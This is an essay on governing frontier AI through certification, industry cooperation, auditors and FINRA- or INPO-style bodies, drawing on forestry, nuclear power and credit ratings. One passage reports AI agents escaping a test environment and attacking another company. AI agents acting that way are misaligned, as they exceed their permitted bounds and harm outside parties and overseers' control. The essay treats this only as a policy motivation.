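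A certifier could try to use private demand to pay for public protection. It might award a data-security mark, which business customers want for their own protection, only to developers that also guard against weapons misuse. If customers paid $100 a seat for the mark, that money would fund both safeguards. But a rival certifier could offer a cheaper mark for data security alone, and customers would have little reason to refuse it.

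### Other people who might apply pressure

The usual reply is that certification never depended on millions of shoppers. In timber, a few large retailers applied most of the pressure, and AI developers also have large customers, as well as insurers, investors and employees. These groups could matter a great deal, but each has reasons to care about some hazards and not others.

Corporate buyers have the clearest reason to worry about leaked data, faulty answers and AI agents that delete the wrong files. They also have reason to fear cyberattacks, since companies are frequent targets. But criminals can attack a bank using a model it never bought, so buying a safer model for its own staff protects the bank only a little. It has even less commercial reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, unless it fears embarrassment over its choice of supplier.

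Corporate buyers can use their size to press for a safeguard. Suppose one group of companies buys 200,000 of the million seats and threatens to leave unless the developer installs the safeguard. If the developer makes more than $400 profit on each of those seats, keeping the contract is worth more than the missing $80 million. A minority willing to leave can therefore get a safeguard that most customers would not fund. The threat is weak if no other developer offers a comparable model with the safeguard.

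Government buyers could represent the outsiders directly, since governments have to deal with epidemics and attacks on power grids. Hadfield and Freedman propose in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that government and company purchasing rules require verification by a licensed private body. To protect the public, such a rule would have to cover everything the developer releases. Otherwise an agency might buy a version with strong safeguards for its own staff while the public version remained unchanged.

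Different parts of a government will want different things. A health ministry has strong reasons to care about biological misuse, while an intelligence agency may want the most capable hacking tool available. In our example, the government could also pay the missing $80 million and get $2 billion of protection, though taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay a company not to endanger them.

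Insurers have a financial reason to ask about a hazard only if a policyholder may have to pay for the harm, which depends on the law. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until liability rules settle who pays when a system causes harm. Insurers already have reason to ask about chatbots' alleged role in self-harm, because people are suing developers over it.

Even partial liability could change a developer's behaviour. If our imaginary developer expected to pay for just 4% of the harm to outsiders, or $80 million a year, that would be enough to close the gap. An insurer could then offer a lower premium to a developer with the safeguard. Liability works best for frequent, moderate harms, because a developer that caused an enormous loss could go bankrupt long before compensating everyone.

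An Ohio bill would give developers that submit to verification by a licensed body a legal presumption that they took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to rebut. Hadfield and Freedman see this as a reason for developers to seek verification. It could also weaken the pressure from insurers, because if the presumption often defeats claims, insurers will care mainly that a developer has been verified and less about how well its safeguards work. The result would depend heavily on how demanding the verification was.

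Investors care about lawsuits, scandals and anything else that lowers the value of their shares. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% thought their firms had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own risk assessment as good. A credible certificate would help such investors, but the survey is small and provides little evidence about the investors behind the largest developers.

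Even with more information, investors would have different motives. A fund with most of its money in one AI developer gains if a dangerous capability sells well, and in a catastrophe it can lose only what it invested. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company would lose on all of them in a catastrophe, so it has more reason to accept lower profits from one developer in return for a safer economy, though it may own too little of that developer to insist on this.

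Employees have the least formal power but probably the best information. They may care about outsiders for moral reasons, and a company that needs scarce researchers can't easily ignore a threat by many of them to leave. Unlike customers, they can also object to a model that the company never intends to sell. But many employees own shares that a delay could make less valuable, and people who are very worried about a company may decline to work there.

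## A handful of developers: cooperation, competition and the nuclear comparison

A developer that spends heavily on protecting third parties may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every developer spent the money, none would lose customers this way. Tens of thousands of forest owners could never negotiate such a deal among themselves, but there are few enough leading AI companies that their heads could meet and negotiate one directly.

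The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are more likely than large ones to pay for something that benefits all their members. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would improve an industry's reputation enough to earn it $100 million. In an industry of 10,000 equal firms, each firm's share of the gain is only $10,000, so no firm will pay for the safeguard alone. In an industry of five, each firm's share is $20 million, so a firm would profit from buying the safeguard even if the others paid nothing. Members of a small group also notice when one of them stops contributing, and can respond.

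This calculation includes only the industry's gains, and a small group can just as easily agree to do too little. A group of carmakers worked together on technology to cut exhaust emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

AI developers can watch one another fairly well in some respects. They can test a rival's new product within hours of its release, and researchers often move between companies. They have a much harder time learning how well a rival guards its models against theft.

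They also have a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) counted every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI as a member. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. But membership is voluntary and no government agency supervises the Forum, so it is more like the early Responsible Care programme than the FSC.

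Each developer that stays out of a scheme also matters more when there are few of them. One certificate holder can leave the FSC with little notice outside its district, whereas a refusal by one of five AI developers would leave a fifth of the industry outside a scheme. Five is only a working number. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (July 2026) described a new model from the Chinese startup Moonshot as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement among American companies would not cover it.

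### What one holdout can undo

Whether a single holdout would ruin a scheme depends on how the separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this in a 1983 article, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a low-lying round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so one citizen who neglects his stretch can leave the whole island flooded. Other public goods depend on the total that people contribute. If ten neighbours give equal amounts towards a park and one drops out, the park loses a tenth of its money.

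Accidents inside AI companies are closer to the park example. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. These percentages are invented to illustrate what happens when most of the developers join a scheme that cuts each member's risk to 0.1%.

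| | Each of four developers | The fifth developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Four join | 0.1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Four join, and the holdout becomes riskier | 0.1% | 3% | 3.4% |
| All five join | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

With four members and one holdout, the scheme still removes 3.5 of the 4.9 percentage points of risk. The holdout then accounts for most of the remaining risk, so persuading it to join is the obvious next task, but the scheme is worth having even without it. The holdout's own risk would have to rise to about 4.5%, more than four times its original level, to cancel the benefit entirely.

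Misuse can work more like the sea wall, because an attacker can pick the least guarded of several equally capable models. If a criminal group has a 1% chance of success with a poorly guarded model and a 0.1% chance with a well-guarded one, its chance stays at 1% until all five developers guard their models well. Safeguards at the first four may still stop people who are less willing to try several models.

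Hirshleifer also described goods that depend on the best single effort, such as a defence in which several batteries fire at one incoming missile and one hit is enough. Safety research is partly like this. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, the others can use it, and it matters little that their own research found nothing.

The third row of the table shows how displacement could undermine a partly successful scheme. Forestry has long had this problem. When certified forests produce less timber but demand stays the same, forests with weaker rules supply some of the missing wood. Using a model of world trade, the economists Gan and McCarl estimated in 2007 that if one region cut its forestry production, between 42% and 95% of the lost production could move elsewhere.

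In AI, the holdout could attract customers who dislike the members' filters or slower releases, then spend the extra revenue on training larger models without taking any more care. However, a slowdown by four developers might make the fifth more careful, since it would have less reason to rush. Safeguards that customers hardly notice, such as locked server rooms, would drive few of them to the holdout. Displacement is therefore a serious objection to some commitments, especially long pauses, but a weak objection to better security.

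### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic relied on a displacement argument in February 2026, when it gave up its original pause commitment. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

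Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger under which Anthropic would stop training above a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can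 make a convincing safety case. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can do so.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which could easily arise among a handful of evenly matched companies. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

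There is a reasonable case for promising to pause only if others do, because that gives rivals a reason to join in, which an unconditional promise would not. But a conditional promise works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Better outside checks on its competitors would therefore make Anthropic's promise stronger.

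The requirement that every competitor be careful is harder to defend. Suppose all four members in the earlier example had the same clause in their policies. One holdout would release them all, and if they used that freedom, the total risk could rise from 1.4% back towards 4.9%. They would lose most of the possible benefit, even though they could have achieved it without the holdout.

GovAI's researchers first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but GovAI pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguards already in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it do so openly now rather than quietly later. In April Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause in other circumstances, and it wrote that under the July version it would "strongly consider pausing"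 even where neither promise applied.

Anthropic's six-week delay to the release of its next model, announced in November, was a small test of whether a company can afford to slow down alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei called the decision proactive rather than a response to an incident, and that the company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. But six weeks is short, and investors had also heard rumours over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking, so the rise is weak evidence that they would tolerate a long pause.

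CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) interpreted the delay as an attempt to nudge other companies into calling for a larger halt. Amodei believes that one company's example influences others. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, since it helps justify building frontier models at all. Still, it's plausible in an industry where a few companies compete for the same researchers.

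### When cooperation might break antitrust law

Developers that slow down independently raise few antitrust questions, but an agreement to slow down together may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output, and a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a joint slowdown, warns that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection.

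In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quoted Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.

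OpenAI didn't think it needed a waiver for the talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a Bloomberg report that these talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broad agreement to slow development. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

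The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the antitrust authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for exchanging warnings about AI weaknesses, but cautions that it does not necessarily settle whether agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases are legal. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols that slowed releases as a side effect.

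On the other side, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, has argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run, and that the law already protects them. He may be right, but a company's lawyers would want more than a plausible argument before the company signed an agreement with its main competitors.

Forest certification mostly avoids the difficulty because the FSC does not tell its members when to sell their timber. An AI standard that told developers which tests to pass, but let each decide when to train and release models, would be easier to defend than a shared timetable. Legislation could go further, because companies would then be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. According to CyberScoop, Amodei is open to legal limits on the computing power used for AI research but prefers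 pauses in training and deployment until developers have matching safeguards, since pauses reward companies for making their models safer.

### How nuclear plants came to inspect one another

Nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent for cooperation among a fairly small number of companies. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there worked out the problem in time, but nobody sent Three Mile Island a clear warning.

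The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year. A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The classic study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

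INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Some members work for INPO, and others are experienced staff on loan from other plants. For about two weeks they watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and interview managers. INPO then scores the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the scores from the public but shows every plant's score to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting.

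INPO therefore operates without the outside pressure that the FSC's public summaries allow, but plant staff can admit mistakes without expecting them to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The chief executives can still embarrass one another, which King and Lenox listed as one way a scheme without formal penalties can work.

Embarrassment was not always enough. According to Rees, INPO criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the two most senior executives left within months. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended a good deal on the NRC's presence.

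The NRC and INPO still divide the work. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and a former NRC official says the regulator has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. INPO membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

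Insurance gives plant owners another reason to care. Camacho reports that insurers consult INPO's best practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also makes owners pay for one another's accidents. Each must buy the maximum available private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. Contributions for all of the roughly 95 reactors could total about $15 billion.

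The Substack writer aashishreddy argues that these shared bills gave operators strong reasons to monitor each other. But Congress introduced the cost-sharing in 1975, and the utilities did not start inspecting one another until after Three Mile Island, which suggests that cost-sharing alone was not enough. The maximum bill was then only $5 million per reactor, though.

### INPO's record

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year, and in recent years the figure has been above 90%. Camacho also notes that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that found INPO's work reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased the time plants spent at full output.

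It is hard to establish how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no American nuclear plants outside it for comparison. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care. A model can estimate what would have happened without INPO, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

Other things changed in the same years. After 1979 the NRC tightened its rules on training, emergency planning and control rooms. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and a few specialist companies bought up reactors. The economists Davis and Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Experience and better equipment must have helped too.

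INPO also didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years despite visits from both INPO and the NRC. There was no accident, so a count of rare disasters can leave out serious safety failures like this one.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), draws lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation, using incident statistics, expert assessments and case histories. They argue that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function by using AI companies' own expertise and resources. That seems right, but they chose two industries in which they believe industry consortia had been key to improving safety. Someone who started with chemicals would be less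 hopeful, so it is more useful to compare the industries. In nuclear power, INPO had expert inspectors, scores that chief executives cared about, and a regulator that could close a plant, all of which Responsible Care, its counterpart in chemicals, lacked in the 1990s.

### Copying INPO for AI

AI developers share some of the motives that held INPO together. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's lawyers, the incident was one of Amodei's main reasons for calling on the whole industry to slow down. CyberScoop described the midterm elections that November as partly a backlash against AI. Voters angry about one company's agents may not distinguish carefully between companies, as the nuclear industry learned when Germany closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident in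 Japan.

AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies. A utility manager from Ohio could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without gaining a competitive advantage, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn a training technique worth billions. AI companies would probably have to lend inspectors only for subjects such as security and incident response, or rely on outsiders such as METR. Competition makes the lesson harder to apply, but not impossible. INPO survived when many electricity markets became competitive, and AI companies could report near misses to a common body without revealing how they train their models.

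The larger gap is that no American agency licenses frontier developers as the NRC licenses reactors, and California's fines are a modest substitute for the power to close a plant. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered proposing a version of INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, insisted that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

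Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new types of reactor, Natura Resources, was in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. INPO's Jeff Place was more optimistic, since the scheme already had 11 suppliers and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies. Some of the newcomers may join once they need insurance. But the founders of most of these companies have never built a reactor, and they did not live through Three Mile Island as the operators of other reactors did at the time. An AI club formed after a shared fright could lose influence over the next generation of developers in the same way, and probably sooner.

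### A FINRA for AI

Congress could prevent holdouts, at least within the United States, by making membership compulsory. American brokerage firms already work under such a system. Thomas, a Harvard law student, explains that they must all belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones often take a few months. The industry funds FINRA's $1.3 billion budget through fees.

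Thomas proposes the same structure for AI, with the Frontier Model Forum in FINRA's place and a new federal agency above it. Companies above certain thresholds for measures such as revenue or computing power would have to join. If a member's model scored above a set level on a biological-risk test, the company would have to complete further tests before releasing it. The Forum could suspend the model and fine a company that released it anyway. Because Congress would have authorised the arrangement, members could coordinate without breaking antitrust law.

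The idea has had powerful supporters. Eastland and Cook reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal that week, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it. Their agreement makes legislation easier to pass, but it is also a reason to look closely at who would control the new regulator.

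FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI version to have perhaps a dozen, each with a seat on the board. When FINRA expels a small broker, most of the others hardly notice. If the AI body suspended one developer's best model, the rivals on its board could gain many of the customers. That might make them too harsh, or they might be too lenient because each expects to need a favour later. Thomas would add independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a federal agency willing to intervene. He also points out that outsiders can watch a dozen companies more closely than the 3,000 among which the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

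Thomas is less worried that the largest companies would write rules to keep out competitors, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. This may be true of today's leaders, but it is less reassuring for a company such as Cohere, which might have to comply with rules drafted by much richer rivals.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a different objection. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. William O. Douglas, later the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation did not work as well as Congress had hoped, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC far more power to review and change private rules. Cato calls this gradual transfer of authority the federalisation of self-regulation, and accepts that some of it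 was justified.

Cato's analysis ties this history to a constitutional dilemma. Congress generally cannot give private bodies coercive power over companies without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court recently concluded, at an early stage of the case, that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could block a model worth billions would need at least as much supervision. But each approval and appeal takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons for using a private body.

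Cato prefers several smaller bodies. One for cybersecurity could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks could answer to the health department. A single technical centre would set common thresholds and minimum tests, and a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a release. This would make good use of existing expertise for some hazards, but no department has long experience with AI systems that escape their developers' control or automate AI research. Evaluators competing for the same few developers would also have a reason to be lenient. Cato recognises this danger and warns against a race toward weaker standards.

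The dilemma is real, but it does not defeat Thomas's plan, because he also wants the supervising agency to have the final say. Most of the work could still move quickly. Private experts could update a test for biological risk every month, and only the rare decision to block a model would need a full federal review.

FINRA's future is uncertain. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports on a bill that would transfer its rulemaking, inspection and enforcement powers to the SEC. One technology executive who works with financial advisers supported the change because the SEC has fewer rules. This is a small point in FINRA's favour, since it suggests that FINRA, like INPO, is stricter in some respects than the government agency behind it.

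## Auditors with few possible clients

The Cato Institute's worry about evaluators competing for the same few developers applies to any scheme in which companies hire their own auditors. The company wants a favourable report, and it decides whether to renew the contract. An auditor who would never take a bribe can still call a major fault minor, or accept a manager's explanation without checking it. FSC certifiers and UL Solutions also take money from the companies they examine, so AI auditors would face a problem that already exists in product certification, and having few clients could make it much worse.

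An auditor with 200 equal clients loses 0.5% of its revenue when one leaves, while an auditor with five loses 20%. If the auditor with five clients normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit and cannot cut costs quickly, it would start losing money when one left.

Having many clients does not fully protect an auditor's independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, an energy company that was hiding its debts. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) blames Andersen's silence on the consulting fees it earned from Enron on top of its audit work. A large accounting firm that audited AI developers as a sideline could still have a local team whose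 careers depended on one developer.

Developers also depend on their auditors. If only three or four bodies can do the work, a developer cannot easily replace one, and journalists would ask why the developer had dropped METR after a critical review. This protects a well-known auditor better than an obscure one.

### Few cases and few experts

An auditor who has visited 200 forests knows what normal practice looks like and can recognise an unusual site. Auditors with many clients are also easier to supervise. Suppose an honest auditor would pass 80% of companies. If it had only five clients, it would pass all of them by chance about a third of the time (0.8⁵ is 33%), so a supervisor could learn little about its honesty from a perfect pass rate. An auditor that passed 200 out of 200 would almost certainly be too lenient. A supervisor of AI auditors would have to read the files instead of counting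 passes, but if an auditor had only five clients, the supervisor could read every file.

Expert staff are also scarce. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for a developer or hope to. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often own shares they cannot sell for some time. An auditor with shares in one developer might be too lenient with it and too harsh with its rivals.

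A rule against every such tie would exclude too many competent people, so legislators have to ban only the worst ties. A California law on AI auditors (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) bars an audit firm from assigning anyone to an audit who worked for the audited company on the same matter in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not discuss employment with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule, so auditors can negotiate for a job once the audit ends.

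### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

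For two years, the regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random. It paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers from independent technical colleges then visited a random sample of the factories, usually within a few weeks, to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, and the economists measured pollution at those factories too.

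Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year were also more honest under the new one. This suggests that the system mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

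Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. The effect is fairly modest, but it is more than researchers could detect from the outside audits that Responsible Care added in 2005. The Gujarat auditors measured the pollution itself, and the regulator could shut down a factory with very bad readings.

The economists tested the changes together, so they could not say exactly how much each one contributed. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be easier to copy than others.

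Central payment would work at least as well with five developers as with 473 factories. It protects an auditor from losing a fifth of its revenue when it offends a client, and a public body can collect five contributions more easily than hundreds. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or a developer could retaliate by leaving and reduce the funding for all audits.

Random assignment would also stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it would break the relationship less completely. With three qualified auditors, each would return to the same developer every three years on average. After several rounds, all three would have seen the secrets of all five companies, which developers would reasonably dislike. Assigning an auditor for a fixed term of two or three years would expose those secrets to fewer outsiders, but it would also give the auditor and the company time to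 become friendly.

A second team can check an auditor's test by rerunning it on a saved copy of the same model and comparing scores, but it can't so easily repeat a judgement about whether managers put pressure on the safety staff. Checking a fifth of all audits would also mean checking only one company a year, so it would be better to repeat part of every audit. Bonuses for accuracy make sense only for the parts that a second team can reliably measure again.

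### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of what happens when companies can choose among certifiers. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest grade. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid an agency to grade each bundle. Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor.

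The official American inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006. The fall in house prices and honest error explain only some of these downgrades. The agencies had badly underestimated how many borrowers across the country could default at once.

Shopping for a certifier can lower standards even when every certifier is honest. Suppose three certifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe product, and their mistakes are independent. If a company can try all three and publish only the best result, its unsafe product's chance of passing rises from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³). Certifiers that notice companies choosing whoever passes their products then have a reason to become more lenient.

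More competition made assessments more lenient in at least two markets. As a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained business in corporate bonds, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well, according to a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn. In New York State, Bennett and colleagues (2013) found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars in emissions tests. Drivers who failed a test were also less likely to return to the same garage.

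The credit rating agencies also had only a few large clients. In 2008, staff at America's securities regulator reported that 12 banks had arranged about 80% of the mortgage deals in their sample. He, Qian and Strahan found that AAA securities issued during the boom years of 2004 to 2006 later fell more in price if the issuer was large. This is consistent with agencies favouring the clients that brought them the most business. Certifiers have therefore had few clients before, and the results were poor.

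Reputation keeps the agencies honest only if mistakes come to light soon enough and cost enough. Before the crash, many people expected it to work, because an agency that nobody trusted would have nothing to sell. But suppose leniency earns an agency an extra $10 million a year, with a 5% chance each year of a scandal that costs it $100 million. The expected penalty is $5 million a year, so leniency is still profitable. Managers may also have moved on by the time the scandal arrives.

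In the real case, the penalties took years. Standard & Poor's agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's $864 million in 2017, and both companies still dominate the market. A damaged reputation can destroy an auditor, as it did when Andersen lost its clients after Enron and collapsed. But Scholl notes that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, because so few remain. They might be even more reluctant to close one of three qualified AI auditors.

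Ratings also had a legal value that did not depend on their accuracy. Financial rules let some banks and funds hold certain securities only if the rating was high enough, so AAA ratings had buyers even when people doubted them. Legal protection for certified AI developers could likewise create demand for certificates that few people trust.

### Proposals for independent verification organisations

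The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI developers predates today's frontier safety frameworks. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that a government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw their licences. Clark and Hadfield hoped that this competition would attract talent and money that public agencies lack. They also discussed credit ratings as a warning about poor design.

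*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes participation voluntary. As a reward, developers that meet a private body's standards are protected from tort liability (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse their models. In the version on Ball's blog, Hyperdimensional, the protection covered all tort claims in the state. The private body would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw the protection, which would also end if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

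Ball gives two reasons for replacing lawsuits with certificates. Judges and juries have to settle technical questions on which experts disagree. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from disclosing an unlikely but serious hazard it has found, since it may later want to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the hazard. The second reason seems strong to the extent that a certifier learns about such hazards in confidence and insists that the company deal with them.

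He also anticipated that developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. He answers that the state can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, after which all of its clients lose their protection. In his example, a certifier agrees to overlook a known security flaw at one developer, and hackers then steal data from hundreds of millions of people. After the state revokes the licence, the certifier's other client, which did nothing wrong, finds a new certifier, but the careless developer may struggle to find one.

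This would give developers some reason to avoid a lax certifier, but the penalty could be hard to use when there are few developers. If three of the five leading developers shared a certifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, so officials might prefer to warn the certifier privately. The penalty also usually comes after the harm, which is too late if the certificate was meant to prevent a catastrophe.

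Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, has promoted such independent verification organisations (IVOs) to legislators. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom representative compared an IVO's work to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a company had kept its commitments. A state would approve several IVOs, and a developer would choose one to test its systems and keep checking them.

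Fathom has since moved somewhat closer to its critics. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that catastrophic hazards such as cyberattacks and loss of control are too serious for verification to be optional. Fathom would keep verification voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one.

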